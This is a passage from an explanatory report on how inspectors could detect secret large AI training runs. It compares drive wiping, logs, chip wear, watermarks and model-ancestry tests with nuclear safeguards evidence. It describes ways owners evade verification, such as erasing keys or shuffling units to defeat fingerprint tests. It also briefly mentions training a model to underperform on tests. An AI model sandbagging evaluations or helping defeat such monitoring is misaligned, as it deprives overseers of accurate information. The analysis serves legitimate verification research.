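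Overwriting a disk takes longer than erasing its encryption key. A 20-terabyte hard disk that writes 250 megabytes a second takes about 22 hours to overwrite, although a thousand disks can be overwritten at the same time. Iraq had at least six hours' notice of each inspection before the one at Fallujah. Six hours would be too short to overwrite large disks completely, but more than enough to erase their keys. Iran had three and a half years at Parchin, which would be enough for any method.

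Erasing a key may not be enough, because somebody may have another copy. Companies often back up their keys or leave copies with a third party in case they lose the original. An inspector who copied the encrypted data could read it years later if the key turned up, just as laboratories were still getting new results from the Turquzabad swipes long after the visit. The method also fails if the owner turned on encryption only after storing sensitive data on the drive.

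### Wiping drives is ordinary practice

An inspector can't treat a wiped drive as a sign of guilt, because responsible companies routinely wipe drives. They do it when they return a drive to a leasing firm or the manufacturer, when they sell old equipment, and when a new customer takes over a machine in a data center. The drives may hold medical records, passwords or trade secrets. In some jurisdictions, losing control of sensitive data counts as a breach even if nobody reads it.

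Official guidance encourages this, and a data center that never wiped anything would be failing its customers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes the erasure standard, says the 2025 revision shifts the focus from decisions about individual drives to a permanent program for the whole organization.

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a cluster trained a forbidden model. If every guilty owner wipes the drives afterwards, and 95 percent of innocent owners also wipe theirs between customers, finding wiped drives raises her estimate only to about 51 percent.

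Under the draft, organizations should document the outcome when they sanitize a drive, and a sample certificate is included for this purpose. Before erasing anything, owners should also check their legal duties to keep records, since US agencies, for instance, may destroy federal records only through set procedures. A careful company may be able to show when and how it wiped a drive, but the certificate would not show which model had been on it.

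### Logs of jobs, machines and network traffic

A large cluster runs a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to machines. It normally records who submitted each job, which machines the job used, and when the job started and ended. An entry for one job that held 1,000 accelerators for 29 days would be much better evidence of a training run than an electricity bill, because it would distinguish a single long computation from thousands of short ones. A climate simulation could also produce such an entry.

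The training program's log can show that a model was trained and how much computation the training took. Engineers usually have the program record the model's size, the amount of text processed so far and the current prediction error. If a log lists 100 billion weights and 1.7 trillion tokens, an inspector can multiply the two numbers together and then by six to get about 10²⁴ operations. A falling prediction error shows that the program was training a model, since a model that only answers questions doesn't improve as it runs.

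Monitoring programs collect temperatures, power use and workload from every machine. Taking 20 readings from each of 1,000 accelerators every 15 seconds produces about 3.3 billion readings during the run. These could show the steady rhythm of training and the pauses for checkpoints. Storing them is cheap, but the details are rarely needed a year later. Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program, deletes its readings after 15 days unless the operator chooses another period. Slurm, a common scheduler, can keep its job records indefinitely. An inspector who arrives after two months may therefore find a record of the job but no readings from it, even if nobody has tried to hide anything.

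The network switches that pass data between servers hold less. They count the traffic on each connection, but usually in working memory, so the counts reset when the switch restarts. Their settings are in permanent storage and can show which servers the owner connected into one cluster. Many operators send the switches' log messages to a central server, where they may outlast the switch. The draft erasure guide includes networking devices among the storage media that may need sanitizing. Even an untouched switch would mostly show that the servers could have worked together on a large job.

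After the model, logs are the most informative records on the machines, but they are among the easiest to change. An engineer can delete or rewrite a text file in seconds. Making a convincing false log takes more work, because the records from the scheduler, the monitoring system and the switches all have to be consistent. Unless someone outside the company already holds a cryptographic hash of the original logs, an inspector can check them only against one another and against outside records.

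### Counters that survive wiping

Some devices keep a record of their use that ordinary wiping does not erase. Most modern drives count their hours of operation and the amount of data written to them, and store these totals apart from the user's files. Nvidia's data center boards permanently record certain memory errors and the faulty rows of memory that the hardware has replaced. Their energy meter is less useful because reloading the driver resets it.

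These totals measure the amount of work but not its purpose. If the example run saved a checkpoint every hour, it would write about 970 terabytes in 29 days, or about 10 terabytes per drive across 100 drives. A busy database could also write that much in a month. Memory errors are even less informative because they are partly random, and a heavily used chip may have none.

Counters can be quite good at exposing a specific lie. If the owner says a rack of drives has never left its packaging, a count of 700 operating hours would be hard to explain. Counters are harder to falsify than a log, but fraudulent sellers have reset the hours on used hard drives to sell them as new.

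### How use wears out a transistor

Wear in the silicon is the closest thing in a data center to the uranium dust at a nuclear site. Running a chip always wears it out slightly, even if the owner has switched off logging.

A transistor is a switch that opens or closes depending on the voltage at its gate. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the rest of the transistor. Holding a voltage on the gate for a long time makes charge collect in this layer and damages some chemical bonds there. The transistor then needs a slightly higher voltage to switch, so it switches slightly late. Engineers call this effect bias temperature instability. Heat and high voltage speed it up, and part of it reverses when the voltage is removed.

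In SRAM, this wear can leave an imprint of the data. An SRAM cell stores a bit in two small circuits that hold each other in opposite states. When the power comes on, the circuit whose transistor switches at the lower voltage usually determines the cell's starting value. In a new chip, random manufacturing differences determine which circuit that is, and roughly half the cells start as ones and half as zeros. Holding the same bit for months wears down the transistor that was switched on to store it, so the cell becomes more likely to start with the opposite bit.

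### Telling used chips from new ones

Researchers developed this into a test because dealers salvage chips from scrap and sell them as new. *Silicon Dating* (Williams, Lind and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that these recycled parts make up 80 to 90 percent of counterfeit electronics. The researchers wanted to recognize a used chip without having measured it when it was new.

The experiments mainly used a Texas Instruments microcontroller with just 512 bytes of SRAM. As a baseline, the researchers switched each new chip on 51 times and recorded how often each cell started as a one. They then raised the voltage and temperature to produce five years' worth of wear in a short experiment. On chips that had held only zeros, the average chance of a cell starting as a one rose by about 9 percentage points, far more than the normal variation between new chips.

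Real programs leave a weaker imprint because their data changes. With five typical programs for small devices, the test correctly identified 72.9 percent of chips with five months of wear and 84.1 percent of those with five years. When Williams and colleagues also accounted for which program a chip had run, the figures rose to 82.8 and 92.0 percent. Most of the measurable change happened in the first three or four months, so the method is better at showing that a chip has been used than at distinguishing three years of use from five.

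An earlier experiment did better by concentrating on the memory cells most sensitive to wear. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) reports that, after off-the-shelf microcontrollers were aged in an oven for nine days, the test wrongly accepted or rejected fewer than one chip in 10,000. However, ageing in an oven is more controlled than ageing in normal service. *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning* (2023) instead used devices that had aged in real deployments, and tried to estimate how long they had been in use.

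Wear also changes other electrical properties. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) describes a test for the slower signals of aged circuits. In *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023), experimenters sent signals into microcontrollers and measured the reflections, which changed after 216 hours of accelerated ageing. Because the program loaded on a chip can also affect the reflections, they loaded the same reference program before comparing chips. They also note that a heavy workload speeds up ageing by using more of the circuit.

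Even perfect versions of these tests would show only whether a data center's chips had been used, which is seldom in dispute because owners buy accelerators to use them. Serving customers for a year should wear a chip as much as training a model does. The tests could help if the owner claimed that a batch of chips was new or had been stored as spares.

### Recovering data from a worn chip

Recovering what a chip held is much harder. Hovanes, Zhong and Guin (2022), in *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs*, stored an image in six commercial memory chips, aged the chips, and partially recovered the image from the states the memory cells took when powered on. As little as four hours of aging at 85 °C was enough for partial recovery.

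Hovanes and colleagues compared each cell's starting state before and after use. If a cell always started as a zero when new and now always starts as a one, it must have held a zero. But if it started as a zero both times, it may have held a one, which strengthened its original tendency, or a zero for too short a time to overcome it. About half the cells in a chip are pushed further in the direction they already favored, so one chip isn't enough to recover the whole image. The researchers combined the data from six chips by majority vote. This worked because all six had held the same image in the same place for the whole period, and the researchers had a record of how every cell behaved when it was new.

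In *Pentimento*, Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023) recovered earlier data from FPGAs, chips whose internal wiring the user can reprogram. They held 64 signal routes at a fixed one or zero for 200 hours, then sent pulses along the routes and timed them to within trillionths of a second. Routes that had held a one aged differently from those that had held a zero, so the timing showed each route's earlier value.

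On a new chip in a 60 °C oven, the time a signal took to cross a route changed by one or two picoseconds for routes that normally take 1,000 picoseconds, and by 10 or 11 for routes ten times as long. On chips rented from Amazon, which may have been up to four years old, it changed by at most 0.2 picoseconds for the shorter routes and at most 2 for the longer ones.

In the most realistic test, a simulated victim used a rented Amazon chip for 200 hours and then gave it up. The simulated attacker had no earlier measurements of the chip and timed the routes only over the next 25 hours. Routes that had held ones still behaved differently from those that had held zeros. Amazon wipes these chips between customers, but wiping removes only the digital data and does not repair the transistors. The result shows that the imprint is readable, but Drewes and colleagues report timing shifts rather than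 an error rate, so it is unclear how many bits of a large file an attacker would get wrong.

The imprint also fades. In the oven experiment, routes that had held ones returned to their original timing after about 30 to 50 hours of different use, while those that had held zeros took more than 200. The imprint may last longer in a chip without power. Drewes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zick and colleagues in which an FPGA held data for 922 hours at high temperature and then sat switched off for several weeks. Zick's group could still recover data, but needed an external timing device far more precise than a cloud customer would have.

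Attackers can also create an imprint by deliberately ageing a chip. Mahmod and Hicks, in *UnTrustZone*, use accelerated ageing to expose secrets inside protected processors, and Arm's *Architecture Security Advisory* (2023) is about ageing attacks on SRAM. But the secret must still be in the chip when the ageing starts, so an inspector who arrives after the owner has erased it cannot use this method to recover it.

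### Why accelerators are a difficult case

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that recovers training data or weights from the wear of a GPU or other AI accelerator. Published work on ageing mostly covers FPGAs or, as in *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems* (2023), small embedded devices. Drewes and colleagues count weights among the secrets at risk on an FPGA that runs a neural network, because its designer may build them into the wiring as fixed values. But those are the weights of a finished model in use, while weights in training change at every step.

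The speed of a GPU makes an imprint even less likely. As *Challenging On-Chip SRAM Security* explains, cells wear roughly evenly if they hold ones and zeros equally often, and an imprint builds up only when the same data returns to the same place. The routes in the FPGA experiment held one value for 200 hours. An H100, by contrast, has a 50-megabyte SRAM cache and can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from its main memory. At full speed, it could replace everything in the cache every 15 microseconds, or about 170 billion times during the example run.

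The wear may not be perfectly even. In a common 16-bit format for weights, one bit is zero in every number smaller than two, which includes nearly all weights. If that bit always landed in the same cells, they might age differently from their neighbors. The difference could conceivably reveal the number format, but companies that only run finished models often use the same format. An experimenter would also need to know the chip's internal layout, which manufacturers keep secret, and read the cache before the chip resets it.

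Ageing can provide physical evidence that an accelerator was busy, but no one has demonstrated a way to tell from it whether the accelerator was used for a training run. The evidence also stays with the chip when it is moved, so if the owner has replaced the chips, the new ones show ageing from wherever they were used before.

The table rates each layer on the five properties of a useful trace.

| Layer | How long it lasts | Does the work always leave it? | What it can show | Tied to the site? | Hard to forge? |
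|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Seconds to minutes without power | Yes | The current program and weights | Only while the machines stay there | Not easily faked on a running job |
| Storage drives | Years, but erasing a key takes under a second | Almost always, since a long run needs checkpoints | Nearly everything about the run | No, drives are easy to move | Depends on the file |
| Job and monitoring logs | Days to years, depending on settings | No | Which job used which machines, and when | Weakly, through machine names | No |
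| Network equipment | Until a restart for traffic counts, years for settings | Partly | How the cluster was connected | Partly | No |
| Firmware counters | Often the life of the device | Usually | Hours, data written, errors | No, tied to the device | Fairly |
| Wear in the silicon | Months or years for signs of use, hours to weeks for data in the FPGA experiments | Yes | Heavy use, and earlier data in special cases | No, tied to the chip | Easy to add by running the chip, hard to remove fully |

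### Forgotten copies

People who try to erase digital records often miss some. A large training run involves many engineers, who may have checkpoints on a test server, graphs in a presentation, error messages in a chat and some of the code on a laptop. Backup software also copies files automatically. The draft of the US erasure guide assumes that an organization knows where its sensitive information is, and warns that an organization that doesn't know will probably lose control of some of it.

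If 200 revealing files are scattered around a company and the staff have an independent 1 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one survives is 87 percent. Inspectors could learn more from a single training log than from a uranium particle, because the log may include the date, the size of the model and the number of chips. Iraq had a similar problem with the paper files of its weapons project.

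An owner can reduce these failures of execution, however. A small team that intended from the start to keep the run secret might create only five such files, which would lower the chance of missing one to 5 percent. If every copy is on an encrypted drive and every copy of the keys is gone, nothing readable remains.

The owner of a uranium workshop can't limit the number of grains in this way, because powder sheds them without anyone deciding to make them. In the earlier example of a spill, about 170 grains were still in the room after a clean-up that removed all but one in a million. Deleting a training log, by contrast, removes the whole record at once. The worn transistors that remain can't replace it, because they would look much the same if the machines had spent a month answering customers' questions instead.

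## The trained model as evidence of the run that made it

An owner who wipes every drive in a data center will usually want to keep a copy of the model's weights, because producing them was the purpose of the training run. A state that trained a model in secret therefore presumably still has the weights somewhere and may be using them. Like enriched uranium, the weights are valuable because making them is the hard step, and anyone who obtains the finished product can skip it.

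Weights are much easier to store and move than uranium. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a solid-state drive the size of a stick of chewing gum. The file would be the same size whether the model was trained at Colossus 2 or over several years at a one-megawatt site. A 10-gigabit-per-second line can send it abroad in 27 minutes. Using the model doesn't require a large site either. The weights would fill the memory of 25 H100s, so four standard eight-chip servers could run it.

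If a thief takes a kilogram of uranium from a stockpile, inspectors can detect the loss by weighing what remains. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so an inventory can't show whether a second copy exists. An owner who has a copy elsewhere can delete the one in the data center before an inspection and still have the model. A copy that inspectors find there may have come from another site or from a public download.

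The contents of the model file show, to some extent, how the model was made, as the isotopes in a uranium grain do for the uranium. Training leaves statistical marks of the data the model learned from and of any earlier model it was built from.

### Marked training data

Early work on these marks borrowed terms from nuclear physics. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) tried to detect whether an image classifier had been trained on a particular collection of pictures. They invisibly altered the pictures before training, called the altered copies "isotopes", and looked for the effect of the changes in the trained classifier.

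A classifier of this kind turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, called its features. It then compares the features with a stored list of the same length for each category, such as cats, and picks the category that fits best. The researchers chose a random direction for each category and adjusted the pixels of each marked picture so that its features moved slightly in its category's direction. Training builds the stored list for cats from the features of cat pictures, so that list shifts in the same direction.

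To test a classifier, the researchers measure the cosine similarity between the secret direction u and the stored list w:

c = (u · w) / (|u| |w|)

The similarity c is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the classifier never saw the marked pictures, c averages zero and has a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of features. With 512 features, the standard deviation is about 0.044, and a similarity of 0.2 or more would arise by chance only two or three times in a million. Combining these probabilities, called p-values, from all 1,000 categories makes the test far more sensitive. A classifier trained from scratch develops its own features, so the researchers first use ordinary pictures to work out how its features correspond to theirs.

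On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million pictures, marking 1 percent of them was enough for a p-value of about 10⁻⁴ and changed the classifier's accuracy by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. Without access to the weights, the test needed marks on about 20 percent of the pictures. The mark also passed to a second classifier trained only to imitate the first one's outputs, as long as at least 2 percent of the original pictures had it. Sablayrolles and colleagues did not test the method against an owner who wanted to remove the mark, and they expected analysis of the features to reveal its direction.

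### Watermarked text

A language model chooses each next token from a list of probabilities, and its developer can mark the text by adjusting them. In one common watermark, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a random quarter of the vocabulary, the "green" tokens, and the program makes those slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens, which make up about a quarter of ordinary text and a larger share of watermarked text.

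Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a second model picks up this preference if it learns from watermarked text. They took a finished Llama model with 7 billion weights and trained it a little further (fine-tuned it) on 100,000 questions and answers, some of which came from a watermarked model. They then gave the Llama model new watermarked text and recorded which token it predicted at each point.

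The test can detect a very small bias because it counts so many predictions. Of 225,000 predictions, an unexposed model should make about 56,250 green ones, with a standard deviation of 205. A count of 57,130, or 25.4 percent instead of 25, would have a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. The test reached that p-value when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was watermarked, even though the testers used none of the text the model had learned from. When they could see only the model's written answers, at least 10 percent of the data had to be watermarked.

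Such a small p-value is reliable only if the test counts independent evidence. Repeated phrases are not independent, and neither are green tokens that the model copies from its context. When Sander and colleagues left these in, the test on written answers gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never learned from watermarked text. An inspectorate that relied on that number would make a false accusation, much as it would if its inspectors brought uranium into a site on their clothes and then detected it in their samples.

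Watermarked text will soon be common. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that the company's future models will mark what they write, to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to The Indian Express's *Will Anthropic’s new AI text watermarking method make Claude’s responses worse?*, this applies to any text longer than 200 tokens, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed the same EU code. Much of this text will end up on web pages that developers use as training data. Anthropic's watermark follows a Google DeepMind method. Sander and colleagues tested two different methods, so their results do not show how strongly Anthropic's watermark would pass into a new model. If it did pass on, it would turn up in the models of honest and dishonest developers alike.

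### How marks weaken and how they can mislead

Further training weakens a watermark. In the experiment by Sander and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on data that was 10 percent watermarked had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵. After a second round of fine-tuning on text written by people, this rose to about 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), however, reports that models trained to write watermarked text stop doing so when fine-tuned on normal text. The two findings are compatible, because a bias too weak to detect in ordinary output may still be detectable when the tester feeds the model the right passages.

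An owner may also train a new "student" model on the answers of an existing "teacher", which is called distillation. Whether a watermark survives distillation depends heavily on the two models. *MarkTune* (2025) describes a watermark in a model's weights that passed to a student of the same design, but leaves smaller students as an open problem. For image generators, *BitMark* (2025) describes fine-tuning a second model of the same design on marked images, then looking for the mark in that model's output. The test detected the mark 99.7 percent of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent on unmarked images. At the same false alarm rate, detection of the *SERUM* (2026) mark ranged from 52 to 97 percent, depending on the second model and the training method.

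Newer designs aim to pass a mark to a student more reliably. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) uses a stand-in for the student to find which word preferences the student would learn most readily. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the student receives only numerical scores for its own answers, and none of the teacher's text, but still acquires the mark. Continued training weakened that mark but left it detectable, and deliberate removal weakened it further.

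Publishers can also mark text with made-up facts. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) wrote plausible passages that give specific attributes to things that don't exist. A model that knows the attributes has probably learned from those passages. Such text is harder for a developer to filter out than a strange string of characters, but anyone can repeat an invented fact. Similarly, *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* points out that an adversary can imitate a watermark to make its owner look responsible.

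Each of these methods also works only if somebody marked the data before the suspect used it. If an inspectorate placed marked text on the open web, a match would show only that a model had learned from the web. A match would be more informative if the marked text were in a dataset that only the suspect was likely to take.

### Ancestry in the weights

Testing whether two models share an ancestor does not require marking either one in advance. Every training run starts from random weights, and training usually leaves some trace of them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this trace to determine whether two models started from the same random weights.

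Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small processing units in an arbitrary order. Swapping two units, along with their connections, has no effect on the model's answers. If two models began separately, unit 1 in the first therefore has no more reason to resemble unit 1 in the second than unit 4,000. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and then compares their positions, using Spearman's rank correlation:

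r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within each pair. The value of r is near zero for unrelated models. If one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, most units pair with their own counterparts, so d is mostly zero and r is close to 1.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models that share a design, which make 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values as low as the smallest number a standard computer format can hold. One related model, Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number its ancestor trained on. In a separate check, the test correctly classified two models as unrelated when they had learned from identical data but had different random starts. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also finds a fingerprint specific to the random start, and tests its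 method on descendants of the same ancestor with up to 500 billion tokens of further training.

An owner can defeat the basic test by shuffling the units, which takes little effort and doesn't change how the model behaves. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that uses the two sets of incoming weights each unit has in these models. The test pairs one model's units with the other's twice, once using the signals from each set of weights, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling moves both sets together, so the pairings still agree. The test recognized related models even after the researchers retrained a whole layer from scratch. Its results behave like p-values in practice, but there is no proof that they always will.

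The basic test has already identified the origin of a leaked model, Miqu-70B from the French company Mistral, by showing that it was related to Meta's Llama 2. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) makes a more contentious claim, which Huawei denied, that Huawei built its Pangu Pro model on Alibaba's Qwen. The evidence is a correlation of 0.927 between the two models in how the spread of certain weights varies from layer to layer. *modelDNA* (2026) cites typical values for this measure of 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models and over 0.9 for related ones, so the result points to a relationship. But *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) cautions that similarity alone does not prove inheritance, and that independently trained models share some of the same patterns. A correlation just above 0.9 is much weaker evidence than a positive result from a test with a known false alarm rate.

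### Traces of the training order

Language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from earlier. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to test whether a suspect model derives from a particular training run, without needing the suspect model's weights. Developers normally shuffle their training text at random. If the suspect model predicts later passages from the run better than earlier ones, it almost certainly derives from that run, because an independently trained model's predictions would not correlate with the random order.

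The tester asks how probable the suspect model finds each of n passages and calculates the rank correlation ρ between that probability and the passage's place in the order. To find the p-value, the tester converts ρ into

t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. With ρ = 0.01 and 10,000 passages, t is 1, and a value at least that high occurs by chance about one time in six. With a million passages, t is 10 and the p-value is about 10⁻²³.

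Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned models and got p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict text. In another experiment, they could still detect the order of the data in an early phase after 2.3 trillion further tokens of training, but the p-value had risen to just under 10⁻⁴ and the test needed 256 million tokens of queries.

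The method also uncovered a mistake in a model's records. According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use, was trained on a version of a dataset with the duplicates removed. The test indicated, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that it was trained on the version that still contained them. An inspector could check an owner's account of a training run in the same way if the account included the order of the data.

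The test is much harder if the tester has only published text. One version needed several hundred thousand tokens even when the suspect had not altered the model. Another needed only a few hundred, but it required retraining copies of the original model, and in small-scale trials it lost its power once the suspect had fine-tuned on 1 percent as many documents as the original run used.

### How far the comparison with isotopes holds

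A laboratory can interpret a uranium grain on its own because natural uranium has almost the same composition everywhere, so any departure from 0.72 percent uranium-235 is informative. There is no natural model to compare with, so tests of a trained model need a specific reference, even when they use only written answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares a suspect model's answers with those of a possible ancestor, and uses unrelated control models to measure how often answers agree by chance. *Stemma* (2026) also needs only answers from the suspect model, but it assumes that the owner has not altered the model to evade the test.

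| Test | What the examiner needs from the suspect model | What else the examiner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Marked images | Weights, or outputs if about 20 percent of the pictures were marked | The secret directions |
| Watermarked text | Its predictions for chosen text, or about 1.5 million tokens of its answers | The watermark's key and text from the watermarked model |
| Shared ancestry | Weights | The weights of a possible ancestor or relative |
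| Training order | Probabilities for chosen passages, which it can estimate from answers | The ancestor's training text, in order |
| Comparison of answers | Answers to chosen prompts | Access to a possible ancestor, and in some methods control models |

A state that trains a model from scratch, never releases it and keeps it at another site gives an examiner nothing to test. The tests become useful if inspectors recover part of a saved model at a suspected site and the state later puts a model into service. Because the second test by Zhu and colleagues can compare individual layers, a fragment of the file might be enough to link it to the model in service. A match would not show that the model was trained at that site. Somebody could have brought in a drive containing the file, or operators could have run the finished model there to answer questions.

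Nothing in the weights identifies the building where a model was trained. Two clusters in different countries could run the same program on the same data and produce the same kind of file. A stored file also doesn't age, so it can't be dated the way uranium can, by the thorium that slowly builds up in it. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned in six stages whose internal signals lined up in the order of the stages, but this reveals only their order and not when they happened.

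The content of a model can at least establish the earliest date for part of its training. A model that contains the result of an election or a watermark first used in August 2026 was trained at least partly after that result or watermark appeared. But an owner could add either to an old model with a few hours of fine-tuning, so the date may not apply to the main training run.

Ancestry tests can also help an innocent owner, such as a company that says it only fine-tuned a public model. *modelDNA* reports that its scan can compare a model with a public one in about two minutes on a laptop. A match would support the company's claim, but it would not prove that the extra training was small. Training Llemma on 750 billion additional tokens took about 3 × 10²² operations (six for each of 7 billion weights and each token), enough to require approval under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

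### Estimating computation from a model's abilities

An inspector who can question a model may try to infer the size of its training run from how capable it is. With a given method and good data, more computation generally produces a better model. If the best known method needed 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain score on a difficult exam, a model with that score would seem to have come from a prohibited run.

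An inspector who has the weights can count them, but the amount of computation also depends on how much text the model processed, which the file doesn't record. The earlier example run used 17 tokens per weight. At that ratio, a model with 7 billion weights would have taken about 5 × 10²¹ operations, which the draft agreement leaves unrestricted. The 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 trained on about 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 290 per weight. That took 8.4 × 10²² operations, which would require approval. The number of weights is even less informative for models that use only some of them for each token.

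Training methods also improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 3 × 10²² in five years. An inspector who still used today's figure would accuse the owner of a run more than 30 times as large as the real one. The owner may also have an unpublished method, which an inspector is least likely to know about if the project is secret.

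Distillation breaks the link between ability and computation more abruptly. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes it as a way to replicate a competitor's abilities at a fraction of the original cost. In an experiment in *TextSeal* (2026), a model with 3 billion weights solved 64.5 percent of a set of school math problems, and its score improved by 10 to 15 percent after brief fine-tuning on a teacher's worked solutions. Such fine-tuning on an assumed 100 million tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly one 500,000th of the draft agreement's limit. Most of the computation behind the new ability would have gone into training the teacher earlier, possibly at another company.

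An inspector would therefore want to know whether a capable model is a student. The ancestry tests can't help, because Zhu and colleagues count a student as independent of its teacher if the two had different random starts. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some comparison models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers. They then measured how well a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning and checked which group it resembled. The test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, which means it should wrongly flag about one in 50 models that weren't distilled from the teacher. However, the study covered only one teacher. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that students also answer questions from their training set with unusually high certainty, which is another sign of distillation.

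Poor performance doesn't clear an owner either, since the owner can train a model to do badly on tests or show inspectors a weaker one. Strong performance is more useful evidence if the inspector can rule out that the model was built from a known model or trained on its outputs. The owner then has to explain where the ability came from, much as Iran had to explain the highly enriched uranium at Kalaye. The owner could credit a better training method, and the inspector could ask for a demonstration on a smaller model.

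## What a delay or a clean-up tells inspectors

Inspection rules partly determine how much time an owner has to clean a site. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the IAEA must give a government at least 24 hours' notice before visiting an undeclared location. For certain inspections of declared facilities, the minimum is two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. The two-hour rule applies when inspectors want to see another place on a site in connection with a routine visit or a check of the site's design, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021).

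Iran's actual delays were far longer than either period. The agency waited about seven months to enter Varamin and Marivan, and more than three and a half years to sample Parchin.

The table compares these periods with the time cleaning takes. The figure for removing servers is a rough estimate for the 10,000 accelerators in the earlier example, which fill 1,250 servers. It assumes 20 pairs of workers with lifting equipment, where each pair removes a server every 15 minutes.

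| Duration | What an owner can do in that time | Notice or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Erase a drive's encryption key | |
| 2 hours | | Minimum for some visits to declared sites |
| About 16 hours | Remove 1,250 servers | |
| About 22 hours | Overwrite 20-terabyte disks | |
| 24 hours | | Minimum for an undeclared location |
| 3 days | Empty a military facility of large equipment | Abu Ghraib, 1991 |
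| Weeks or months | Raze a compound, scrape the soil and haul away the rubble | |
| About 7 months | | Varamin and Marivan, 2020 |
| Over 3.5 years | | Parchin, 2012 to 2015 |

For a uranium site, 24 hours is a sensible limit on the notice given before an inspection. In a day, workers can mop the floors and drive away some drums, but they can hardly replace the concrete and the ventilation ducts. No workable notice period is short enough for a data center with encrypted drives. Even if inspectors arrive unannounced, staff can erase the keys in the minute it takes a guard to check passports.

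### What late access is still worth

The IAEA's visits in Iran were still useful after long waits. The agency's head reminded its board in June 2025 that inspectors had found uranium at all three undeclared locations they entered in 2019 and 2020. At Varamin, the grains had already survived 16 years in the ground, so another seven months made little difference to them unless Iran used that time to dig up more of the site.

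A delay does more harm when inspectors want to find the uranium itself. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the war began in June 2025. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where some of this material had been stored. By June it could no longer say how large the stock was or where it was. If Iran lets inspectors back in, however, they can weigh whatever it shows them and compare the total with the earlier estimate.

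A data center can lose most of its evidence on the first day. An inspector who arrives after seven months may find almost as much as one who arrives after a week, because an owner who meant to erase the drives would have done so before either arrived. The later inspector can still count the chips, measure the power supply and look for forgotten copies of the data. But if the owner was thorough, she probably won't learn what the chips computed.

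Proof of a training run may also come too late to act on. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. If monitors detect a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, he argues, they have provided "information, not a warning". The particles at Varamin were not a warning either, since they came to light long after the plant had closed. But they gave the agency a reason to ask where the plant's uranium and equipment had gone, and both are much harder to duplicate than a model file.

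### How far a clean-up should raise suspicion

When cleaning has removed the direct evidence, inspectors may ask whether the cleaning itself is evidence. The answer depends on its likelihood ratio: how many times more often guilty owners clean than innocent ones do. A ratio of 1 means that cleaning is uninformative. To update a suspicion, an inspector expresses it as odds and multiplies:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

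Two examples with invented numbers show how much the ratio matters. In both, the inspector starts with a 20 percent estimate that forbidden work took place, or odds of 1 to 4.

In the first case, someone has torn up the floors of a suspected uranium workshop. Suppose 80 percent of guilty owners would do this and 10 percent of innocent ones. Guilty owners are then 8 times as likely to do it, so the odds of guilt rise from 1 to 4 to 2 to 1, and the suspicion rises from 20 percent to 67 percent. Among 100 such workshops, 16 of the 20 guilty owners and 8 of the 80 innocent ones would have torn up their floors.

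In the second case, someone has wiped the drives of a suspected cluster. Suppose 95 percent of guilty owners would have done so, and 70 percent of innocent ones, since companies wipe drives routinely. Guilty owners are then only about 1.4 times as likely as innocent ones to have wiped their drives. Among 100 clusters, 20 of them with guilty owners, 19 guilty and 56 innocent owners would have wiped their drives, so the suspicion rises from 20 to about 25 percent.

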